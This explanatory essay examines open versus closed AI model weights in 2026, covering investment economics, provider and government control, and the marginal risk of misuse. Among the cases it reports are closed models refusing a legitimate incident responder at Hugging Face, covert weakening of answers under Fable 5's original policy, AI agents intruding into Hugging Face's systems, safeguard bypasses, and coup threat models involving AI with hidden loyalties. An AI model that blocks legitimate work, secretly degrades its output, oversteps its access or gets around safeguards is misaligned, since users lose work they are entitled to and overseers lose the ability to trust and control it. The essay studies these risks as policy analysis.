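If all developers stopped releasing weights, users of open models would quickly fall behind. Mozilla's estimates of a 4.4-month lag and a 5.5-month doubling time for task length imply that, a year after the last open release, closed models could handle tasks about 2^((12 + 4.4)/5.5) = 7.9 times as long as open ones could. That gap might not matter to a clinic that translates leaflets, but it probably would to a software company competing with customers of the newest closed models.

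In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he worried in 2016 that anyone with an open model could become their own frontier laboratory. He now thinks that people can use such a model "but not improve upon it". This is slightly too strong, because fine-tuning often improves a model at a particular job. But most users cannot produce the next generation themselves, so they depend on developers for it.

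Zuckerberg said Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). That could limit what Meta publishes, but it does not give the board or Meta's users a say in what the company trains. Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the shareholder votes, still makes the final decision on that.

### Would open weights leave the state to pay?

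In a post on X on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Dean Ball argued that open release could eventually leave the decision to the government. Ball advised the White House on AI before he joined OpenAI, which has a direct financial interest in how much people will pay for closed models. Lambert, who disagrees with parts of the argument, says Ball personally supports open models.

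Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they slow AI progress. Investors pay for a training run because they expect to earn the money back while the new model is ahead of its competitors. If a free model soon does nearly as well, customers leave or demand lower prices, so investors have less reason to finance the next run. When challenged, Ball limited this claim to the development of better models. As cloudmagazin (2026) reports, he thinks open models spread existing abilities about as fast as closed ones.

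He then considers who would pay for training if private investors could not profit from it. He thinks one probable outcome is that the state provides AI as a public good, which he calls "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape". He writes that when he was in government, a surprising number of "accelerationists", people who want faster AI progress, lobbied him to support a federally funded data centre. It would have cost at least $10 billion, and perhaps more than $100 billion, and its purpose was to let start-ups train models at a subsidy and give them away. A government that pays for training can set conditions on what companies train. If private developers disappeared, nobody else could afford to build a rival, and control over the next model would be more concentrated than it is now.

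How much open models threaten investment in new models depends on how many customers stay with the original developer and how far it has to cut its prices. Suppose the invented company Alder spends $3 billion training Wren 2, which earns $500 million a month, after running costs, while it is the best model available. Alder would recover its money in six months. If an equally good open model appears after four months, Alder will have earned only $2 billion. If every customer then leaves, Alder loses $1 billion, and investors would hesitate to fund Wren 3. If Alder keeps half its monthly profit, it breaks even in the eighth month.

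There is good evidence that open models follow closed ones within months and cost much less, but weaker evidence that customers then abandon closed models. Closed models took nearly all the spending on OpenRouter in 2025, and Anthropic's revenue was still far larger than Moonshot's in mid-2026. These figures come too early in the competition to rule out a later shift. Neither Ball nor the critics discussed here measured how open releases change investment in training.

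Open weights are also only one reason why a lead is short. Closed developers overtook each other every few months in 2025. Competitors can also distil a closed model through its API, and Anthropic says that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Ball and Lambert both doubt that distillation explains most of the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Even if all American companies kept their weights private, rivals could still catch up and reduce those companies' profits.

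Lambert accepts that open models will slow investment by the closed companies. He expects lower profits to leave them less to reinvest and lower valuations to make raising money harder. He does not think either effect will stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He considers the slowdown good for society because it gives people more time to deal with new AI abilities and leaves less power with a few laboratories. Someone who wants faster progress in medicine could agree that the slowdown will happen but regret it.

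Others deny that openness slows progress. The X user who reposted Ball's text replied that nothing speeds up progress as much as sharing knowledge openly. Lambert gives a supporting example. Academics helped develop Gated Delta Networks, a more efficient way for a model to keep track of earlier text, and published the method in late 2024. By mid-2026, Moonshot, Alibaba and others were using related designs in large models. Such sharing lowers the cost of the next model, which Ball's argument leaves out. But in this example the benefit came from a published method, and a company could publish methods while keeping its weights private.

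In *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), published on the law-and-economics site Truth on the Market, Kristian Stout disputes the argument that cheap models lead to state control, writing that "a commodity is not communism". Economists define a public good as something that many people can use at once and that nobody can easily be stopped from using. The state does not have to provide such goods, and open-source software is a standard example of one that private suppliers provide. Linux copied many functions of Windows, yet companies kept investing because they could earn money from the phones and cloud services that ran on it.

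Linux shows that private companies sometimes pay for public goods, but its costs are easier to share than those of a large training run. Thousands of programmers can each contribute a small improvement to Linux, and a company that needs a particular feature can pay for just that. With a training run, somebody has to commit the money before the model exists, and each company that would benefit may prefer to let another pay. Stout also argues that Ball cannot hold both that frontier models remain valuable and that open weights will destroy the investment behind them. But a product can be very valuable to its users and still unprofitable for its maker if others can copy it cheaply, which is why governments grant patents on new medicines.

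Developers still have several private sources of money for open models. Nvidia can fund them from chip sales, and Meta from advertising. Moonshot and Meta can charge the larger hosting companies under their new licences, or sell their newest model for some months before publishing it. These methods may not raise enough for ever more expensive training runs, but Ball's account of the lobbying does not show that they have failed.

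How much control a government would gain also depends on how it pays for models. If one government financed the only frontier model, its officials could decide which abilities and languages to develop and who received the results first. If a dozen governments each paid for their own, or gave the money to universities without choosing their projects, control over the next model could be less concentrated than it is among today's companies. Once a government had published a model's weights, its successors could cancel the next model but could not stop people from using the one already released.

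## How much control do closed models give to companies and governments?

The developer of a closed model decides who may use it, for what purposes and on what terms, and can change those decisions at any time. A government with authority over the developer can make some of these decisions itself. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to keep two new models from all foreigners, and the company had to switch both off for everyone. The more widely used of the two stayed off for 18 days. Open weights protect users against losing access in this way, but they do much less to limit the power of whoever holds the strongest models.

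### What a provider can do to its users

Because a closed model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can refuse requests, monitor users, change how the model behaves, set the price, and withdraw the model.

Refusals come partly from the model's training and partly from classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI models that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes classifiers that check answers about hacking and biology as the model writes them. In high-risk cases, the system can pause the answer, have a larger model review the whole conversation, and withhold the text before the user sees it. OpenAI can then look through the user's other conversations for a pattern.

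Anthropic keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) admits that this policy has hurt customer relations. The company has also changed the terms of use at short notice. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on the model for the first week of July, and then had to pay for it with credits.

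Many of these powers have good uses. The records that let a provider read a law firm's questions also let it catch a criminal planning a break-in. Competition limits these powers, since customers who dislike one company's prices or rules can switch to another. But customers can only react to what they notice, and switching doesn't help if every provider has the same rule or if the same government gives orders to all of them.

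### Access by invitation

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. Instead, it gave access to a consortium of technology firms (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, 2026) through a programme called Project Glasswing, and promised up to $100 million in free use (Quartz, 2026). Mythos had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison accepted Anthropic's reasoning that the software industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

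Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. On 9 June it released a newer model in two versions, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for everyone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two have the same weights. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about hacking, they pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Fable performs about as well as Opus on these tasks. Two customers using the same weights can therefore have very different abilities, depending on whether Anthropic has approved them.

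By December, security teams and life scientists could apply for the latest version through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This structured access gave defenders a chance to repair flaws before attackers had a tool as good as Mythos. Publishing the weights would have given the model to attackers and defenders at the same time. But structured access also let a private company decide which firms could protect themselves first.

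### Weaker answers without notice

Fable 5's system card originally described a restriction on helping users develop frontier models. If a user asked for help with, for example, the software that coordinates thousands of processors during training, Fable would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Anthropic has since replaced the original wording, which Willison (2026) preserved. The company planned to weaken answers by rewriting users' prompts, adjusting the model's internal calculations, or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

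Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. The company's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

Many researchers were furious. Lambert called the policy "anti-science" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power.

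Anthropic apologised a day after the launch and said it would make the restriction visible. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a robust one takes longer to build, while an invisible safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable now passes these requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user each time.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thought the reversal did not address the main issue. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he writes of Anthropic, "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists need a few companies' approval to do advanced research. He proposes a well-funded research commons, but does not want openness at all costs.

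Public anger ended the secrecy within days, so public pressure can constrain closed developers. But critics knew about the policy only because Anthropic had disclosed it. A user who got a slightly worse answer would probably not have worked out why. Anthropic also kept the restriction, so a company with one of the best tools for AI research can withhold that tool from people trying to overtake the company. This extends Anthropic's control from its own next model to other people's models, which someone who fears a race between AI developers may consider a benefit.

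Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machines does not face this problem, though a customer of a hosting company might.

### How a government switched off two models

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Its older models stayed available.

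A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called the order unprecedented. The government had not published the order when lawyers examined the case in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and reported that less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to a headline in Fox Business' *Trump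 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the danger, but the government published no evidence that could be used to check the company's account.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the order did little to stop attackers, because they could do the same things with Kimi K2.7. The order still cut off all of Fable's customers, and no American official could have recalled Kimi K2.7 in the same way.

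On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, computing power for government tests, and advance copies of its reports on threats, some of which continued earlier cooperation. Lutnick described the outcome as a decision to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The government had gained considerable influence over the release of future models without a new law.

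OpenAI had a similar experience. On 26 June it introduced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of trusted partners. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which companies could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its restrictions as voluntary too, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners.

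OpenAI complained that this process kept its best tools from the people who needed them, including defenders against cyberattacks, and said it should not become the norm. It had just seen a competitor lose its two best models and may not have felt free to refuse. But Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source saying that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before the order against Anthropic, so fear cannot fully explain why it cooperated.

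Some people would rather have an elected government make these decisions than a company. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but it objected to a secret letter that took effect immediately. That procedure was especially hard on customers abroad. A French hospital that relied on Fable 5 lost access because of a decision by the US government, which its patients and staff could not vote out.

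### When closed models refused to help a victim

In July 2026, AI agents broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team wanted to use an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruders, which meant submitting real attack commands to the model. The team first tried closed models, which blocked the requests because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

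The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The job took hours instead of the usual days, and the attack data and stolen passwords stayed inside the team's company.

Fortune (2026) later reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that refused. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the intrusion and that it had not intended this. Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against an American one.

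After the incident, Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model that they can run themselves before they need it. Hugging Face benefits when people use open models, but it did not use the incident to attack safeguards in general. A closed provider can reduce the problem by vetting defenders in advance and relaxing its rules for them, as Anthropic now does for several models. This doesn't help a victim who learns only during an attack that it needs permission.

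The refusals came shortly after Anthropic had tightened Fable's rules on cybersecurity to address the government's concerns. Nobody has shown that the new classifier caused them, but a stricter classifier is more likely to block such requests. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded to the incident by saying that there was no reason to limit American models "on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Yet the administration he advised had lifted its order against Anthropic only after the company blocked more of these tasks.

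### The July letter

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights, appeared on 24 July, while officials in Washington were debating whether to restrict Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. About 25 companies signed at first, according to Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026). The list later grew to about 270 names.

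The signatories argue that customers want assurance against lock-in, which means becoming so dependent on one supplier that leaving is impractical. A company that has a model's weights can keep control of its own data, adapt the model to its needs, run it anywhere, and keep what it has learned. They also argue that being closed does not make a model safe, since closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates "single points of failure", parts whose breakdown stops everything that depends on them.

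They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. In response, they propose letting more people study the models and build defences. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more compute, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

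The events of June support the warning about lock-in. Anyone who had built a product on Fable 5 had to replace the model overnight, though they had done nothing wrong. The damage was limited because Fable was only three days old and customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. It would have been greater if the government had cut off a model that hospitals or banks had used for years, or had sent the same letter to every American developer.

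The warning about single points of failure also applies to open models, which protect users well against losing access but less well against a shared defect. If one of Alibaba's popular Qwen models has a hidden flaw, thousands of products may have inherited it, and Alibaba cannot correct all the copies. Outsiders do have a better chance of finding the flaw, because they can examine the weights. And nobody can switch off every copy of Qwen with one letter, as the government did with Fable.

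Most of the signatories have something to gain. Chipmakers and cloud companies profit from cheap models, as do hosts such as Together and Fireworks. Others, such as Notion and Replit, buy AI for their products and want to pay less for it. The Linux Foundation and EleutherAI have a longer record of supporting openness for its own sake. Google and OpenAI eventually signed too. Anthropic did not sign, and replied separately that it had never called for a ban on open weights.

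The signatories object to a market in which a few companies supply the models. They say that open weights will also increase competition in chips and cloud services, but they propose no limits on the companies that dominate those markets. Several of those companies signed the letter, and self-interest may explain the omission, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Could exclusive access help a small group seize power?

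Losing a model or paying too much for it is a moderate harm. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that much more advanced AI could cause a far worse one by enabling a few people, or even one person, to take over a country, including an established democracy. The paper is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, which no model was close to doing in 2025. A year later, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, so AI may soon surpass the best experts in hacking.

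The argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay an order or tell a journalist about it, and workers can strike. If AI systems can do all these jobs, a leader no longer needs the cooperation of the people who now do them. The three researchers see three ways in which this could go wrong:

- Governments and armies might use AI systems that openly obey one leader.
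- A developer might secretly train its systems to serve someone other than their apparent user.
- A few people might have exclusive access to abilities that nobody else can match.

Davidson and his co-authors expect fewer companies to be able to afford frontier training as costs rise. The first company to automate AI research could improve its models much faster than its competitors, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security reasons. Access could also narrow inside the leading company. Many employees now use its strongest models because their research requires it. Once AI does that research, only the executives may still need access, and they could exempt themselves from the rules that restrict dangerous uses.

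Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of such a system. Its chief executive could have the copies design weapons and manage automated factories, without human staff who might report the plan. A president could use superior hacking abilities to take control of an army's robots. Less dramatically, a head of state could use the best strategic advice in the world to win elections, find legal loopholes, and gradually remove the checks on their power.

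These scenarios need abilities and machines that do not yet exist. The researchers call the risk "alarmingly high" without estimating its size, and they agree that it is much greater if one project has a long lead. In 2025 and 2026 several companies had models of similar ability, which made exclusive access difficult. Frequent changes in which company leads are good protection against this kind of coup, as long as they continue.

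Davidson and his co-authors do not recommend publishing everything. They want several public bodies to oversee military AI, and the people who secure critical systems to get powerful hacking abilities first. They would give employees and outside auditors access to the AI that does AI research, to detect hidden loyalties. They would make strategic abilities public if possible, because these do little harm when everyone has them but a great deal when only one side does. They also advise governments not to merge AI projects unless necessary to reduce other risks.

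Project Glasswing follows part of this advice because it gave a dangerous ability to many defenders first, although one company chose them. The arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with the US government in June fit the advice less well. They let government testers check the companies' work, but mainly gave the executive branch early access. Forethought recommends comparable access for legislators from all major parties, auditors and other outsiders, because a head of state is one of the people most likely to attempt a takeover.

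### How far open weights are a remedy

Open weights let users stop depending on a provider. Once Hugging Face had GLM-5.2 on its own machines, Z.ai could not refuse its requests, read its passwords, weaken the answers or switch the model off. Customers of closed models can benefit too, because a provider has a reason to keep prices down and avoid needless refusals when its customers can switch. But the same pressure also discourages justified refusals. If Sacks's advice were general policy, the most permissive capable model would set the standard for all the others.

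A substitute only has to be good enough for the task, which for GLM-5.2 was sorting through an attack log. But keeping a powerful group in check may require AI about as good as theirs, and open models trail the best closed ones by several months. This lag could matter much more if AI research becomes automated. If progress became ten times as fast and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would equal 40 months of progress at the current rate. It might grow further, because the leading company would be using a better model to do its research.

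Open models can still help with defence. Thousands of organisations with slightly weaker models could fix many of the flaws that an attacker with the best model would look for. But they would have to do this before the attack, and an attacker with a large enough lead might find flaws that none of them could find.

Open-weight releases also don't give outsiders access to the models that companies keep internal. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face intrusion involved GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". People outside the company could not download or distil that model. If a company's executives used such a model to gain power, a competitor's open release would not reveal it. Audits, disclosure rules and whistleblower protections address this problem more directly, and Forethought recommends all three.

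Even if everyone had the same model, some would have more computing power to run it. Davidson and his co-authors note that their warnings about strategic AI also apply when many people have access to a model but only a few have the processors to get the best results from it.

Would-be rulers can download open models too. This matters most for the danger of AI officials and soldiers who obey one person, because that danger does not depend on exclusive access. A ruler could take a good open model, fine-tune it to follow orders without objection, and run it on the state's own machines. The developer could not detect or stop this. A closed provider can forbid such uses in its contracts, monitor for them and cut the customer off. The three researchers want companies to put such limits into their contracts with governments, but a company may not be able to enforce them against its own government.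 When Anthropic received the order of 12 June, it disagreed but obeyed the same day.

Publishing weights has a mixed effect on hidden loyalties. Outsiders can test an open model for as long as they like without the developer's permission. But Forethought wants auditors to see the training data and preferably the code, since a skilled developer might leave few traces in the finished model. Most open-weight releases include neither. A developer could also publish a model with a hidden loyalty, hoping others would build on it.

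The United States and China both have capable AI developers at home, so open weights change relatively little for their governments. Open weights matter more to the ruler of a smaller country that cannot train a frontier model. If the country relies on a foreign company's closed model, the company could cut the ruler off if he began using it against his opponents, but the company or its government could also cut off the country's hospitals. Neither could cut off anyone using an open-weight model that the country runs itself.

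## How does open release change the power to do harm?

A person who downloads a model gains control over their own work and sometimes power over other people. With an open model that is good at finding software flaws, a shopkeeper can secure her own website or break into a competitor's. The competitor can download the same model, but it protects him only if he finds and fixes the flaw before she exploits it. Other abilities, such as better translation, give users little power over anyone else.

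Suppose one person in a town of 1,000 can break into any computer, leaving the other 999 at that person's mercy. If everyone gains the same ability, power is more equal, but each resident now has 999 potential attackers. In Pettit's terms, residents are free only if they can stop others from interfering with them, and having the same tool as an attacker may not be enough to do that.

People broke into computers long before open models existed, and criminals misuse closed models too. Judging a release requires separating the power it adds from the power people already had.

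### How to measure the harm a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues call this added harm marginal risk. They assess it in six steps, illustrated here by a fraudster who uses an open language model to write convincing emails to a company's staff.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone fraudster works differently from an intelligence service.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Fraudsters have long written such emails by hand.
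3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. A filter that blocks suspicious links may work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against any new risk, for example by improving the filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

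When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. Those six could not show on their own that open models had made society less safe, though they were not necessarily wrong. Researchers disagreed partly because they skipped different steps. For example, one team might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, and another might reply that the same information is already online.

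How dangerous an open release seems also depends on what it is compared with. It looks dangerous next to a closed model with perfect safeguards, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that closed models' safeguards fail too. Almost any new release looks harmless if the comparison is with the best open model already available. OpenAI approved the release of gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the leading closed models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

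Bengio and colleagues point out that small increases in risk can compound. If each of 20 releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the final risk is 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times the original, although no single developer added much. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of.

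### Why safeguards do not last

Anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, often at little cost. Most users could not do this themselves, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one skilled team can publish an altered copy for everyone else. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose.

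A responsible developer therefore has to test what its model could do after someone has tampered with it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it for harmful uses and reported that these versions stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. But researchers cannot yet estimate the worst case reliably, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

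The most durable safeguard so far is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that undoing this filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after training. The tests used models that work with proteins instead of words. Further training on the missing data restored almost all of the lost ability, though larger models needed more training. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder but not impossible, and it doesn't help if a user can supply the missing information in a prompt.

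### Sexual images made without consent

Sexual imagery is the clearest case of added harm. People had long used Photoshop to make fake nude pictures, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image generators added to the harm because users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and people with no editing skill could then use the fine-tuned models. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. The developer of a closed image generator can block such requests, but users of an open one can easily get around its restrictions.

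Some of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so stricter rules for future releases would not remove the copies people already have. Kapoor and colleagues would instead target models tailored for this purpose and the spread of the images. Both measures work less well on anonymous or encrypted services.

In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps on their classmates. The survey does not show what share of the images came from open models, and many victims never report the abuse. The case against open models therefore rests more on how people make the images than on measured totals.

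Most of the victims are women and girls. If a girl's classmates make such images of her, being able to make them too does not help her. Her protection depends on her school, the police and the companies that host the images.

### Cyberattacks

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. They knew of no attackers who had successfully used open models for this, and they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools.

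Attackers now use AI regularly. Bengio and colleagues describe a case from November 2025 in which a hostile group used a company's models to automate 80% to 90% of the work of an intrusion. The company discovered this because it could monitor how customers used its models. Nobody can monitor a model on a criminal's own server, so a lack of similar reports about open models is weak evidence that criminals don't use them.

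Tests of what open models can do give more direct evidence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by four months on 70 short tasks and by nearly seven on simulated attacks on whole networks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Safeguards were little obstacle, since repeating a refused request was usually enough to get past them. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models in AISI's tests.

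AISI then tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded six and seven times. In another test, on 41 recent flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so in about 20 cases.

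The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, which criminals cannot easily do. A real attacker has to choose between a stronger closed model, which may refuse to help and get them reported, and a weaker open model without those risks. Success in one attempt out of ten can be enough for someone who attacks many companies. But the simulated network had no active defenders, the attacker started with access to it, and its designers had made sure a way through existed. The results are good evidence of a danger to small, badly protected organisations, but weaker evidence of a danger to well-protected ones such as banks.

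Open weights can also make an attack harder to stop. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that gets new code from an online AI service while it runs. The provider can disable this malware by closing the attacker's account. Malware that carried its own open-weight model could not be stopped this way, though in early 2026 capable models were still too large for that.

Defenders can use the same abilities. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Defenders also know their own systems better than outsiders do. However, they have to find and repair every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and it has found that this lag has shortened.

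Together, these results suggest the low rating from 2024 is out of date. Open models now add a real ability to attack weakly defended networks, but nobody has measured how many attacks they have caused.

### Biological weapons

A biological attack could kill far more people than the other misuses discussed here, but there is less evidence about how much open models add to the risk. Building a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Open models add much to the danger only if they help with something that would otherwise stop the attacker.

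Models have become good at the intellectual part of biology. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they outperform PhD-level experts at solving laboratory problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether this helps beginners with computer-based tasks, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that experts had attempted. The models often did better alone than with a beginner, so some participants were not making good use of them.

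*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which beginners attempted five tasks in a real laboratory, chosen to resemble the steps of making a virus. Participants with language models were not significantly more likely to complete the full set than those with only the internet. Advice apparently could not make up for a lack of hands-on skill, at least with the models of mid-2025.

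Neither experiment compared open models with closed ones. Even if language models in general provide a large benefit, an open release adds risk only if the closed alternatives refuse to help. Several leading developers have strengthened their closed models' biological safeguards since 2025, which makes an equally capable open model more attractive to an attacker.

The American start-up Reflection tried to measure the marginal risk of its own open model, Beam, before releasing it. In a trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), beginners used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help. The trial was small, and one participant's unusual result strongly affected the findings. It covered only one virus and no laboratory work, and it left out trained biologists, who may need less help and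 make better use of it.

Specialised biological models need separate attention because most are already open. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Researchers also use such tools to design medicines, so restricting them would hinder that work.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. It is some evidence of safety for models people have used for years, but much weaker evidence for models that are only months old. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still considers it unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones.

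### Why the most optimistic developer decides

Because a release is permanent, a dangerous model spreads even if only one of the developers that have such a model publishes it. If 100 developers each have an independent 1% chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that someone can take a harmful action even if everyone means well. In the paper's model, several people independently estimate the value of an action, and each acts if their estimate is positive. The action therefore happens whenever the highest estimate is positive, even though the average estimate may be accurate. Suppose the true value is −1 and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then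 has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence or consider why everyone else has held back. In one version of the model, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead if they estimate the action's value to be above zero, but if four people are able to act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 1.

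The 63% figure assumes that developers decide independently. Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If all 100 always reached the same decision, the chance of a dangerous release would be 1%. Imitation can raise the risk, because one release makes the next look less risky by comparison. If only ten companies could train the model and they decided independently, the chance would be 9.6%. A company that needs customers may also release a model for commercial reasons, even if it has estimated the danger correctly.

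The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If 20 bodies could each block a beneficial release, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so by mistake, the release would be blocked 64% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also make this point, using the United Nations Security Council as an example. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting alone. Someone who publishes what a cautious majority wanted to withhold may be right. That defence is weaker for dangerous models than for unpopular ideas, because the people harmed by a mistaken release cannot undo it.

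### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to spread technology without spreading danger. He argued that people are freer where defence is easier than attack, as in mountainous Switzerland, so societies should speed up the technologies that favour defence. His examples included secure software, better ventilation against airborne disease, and tools that help people check claims without a central authority.

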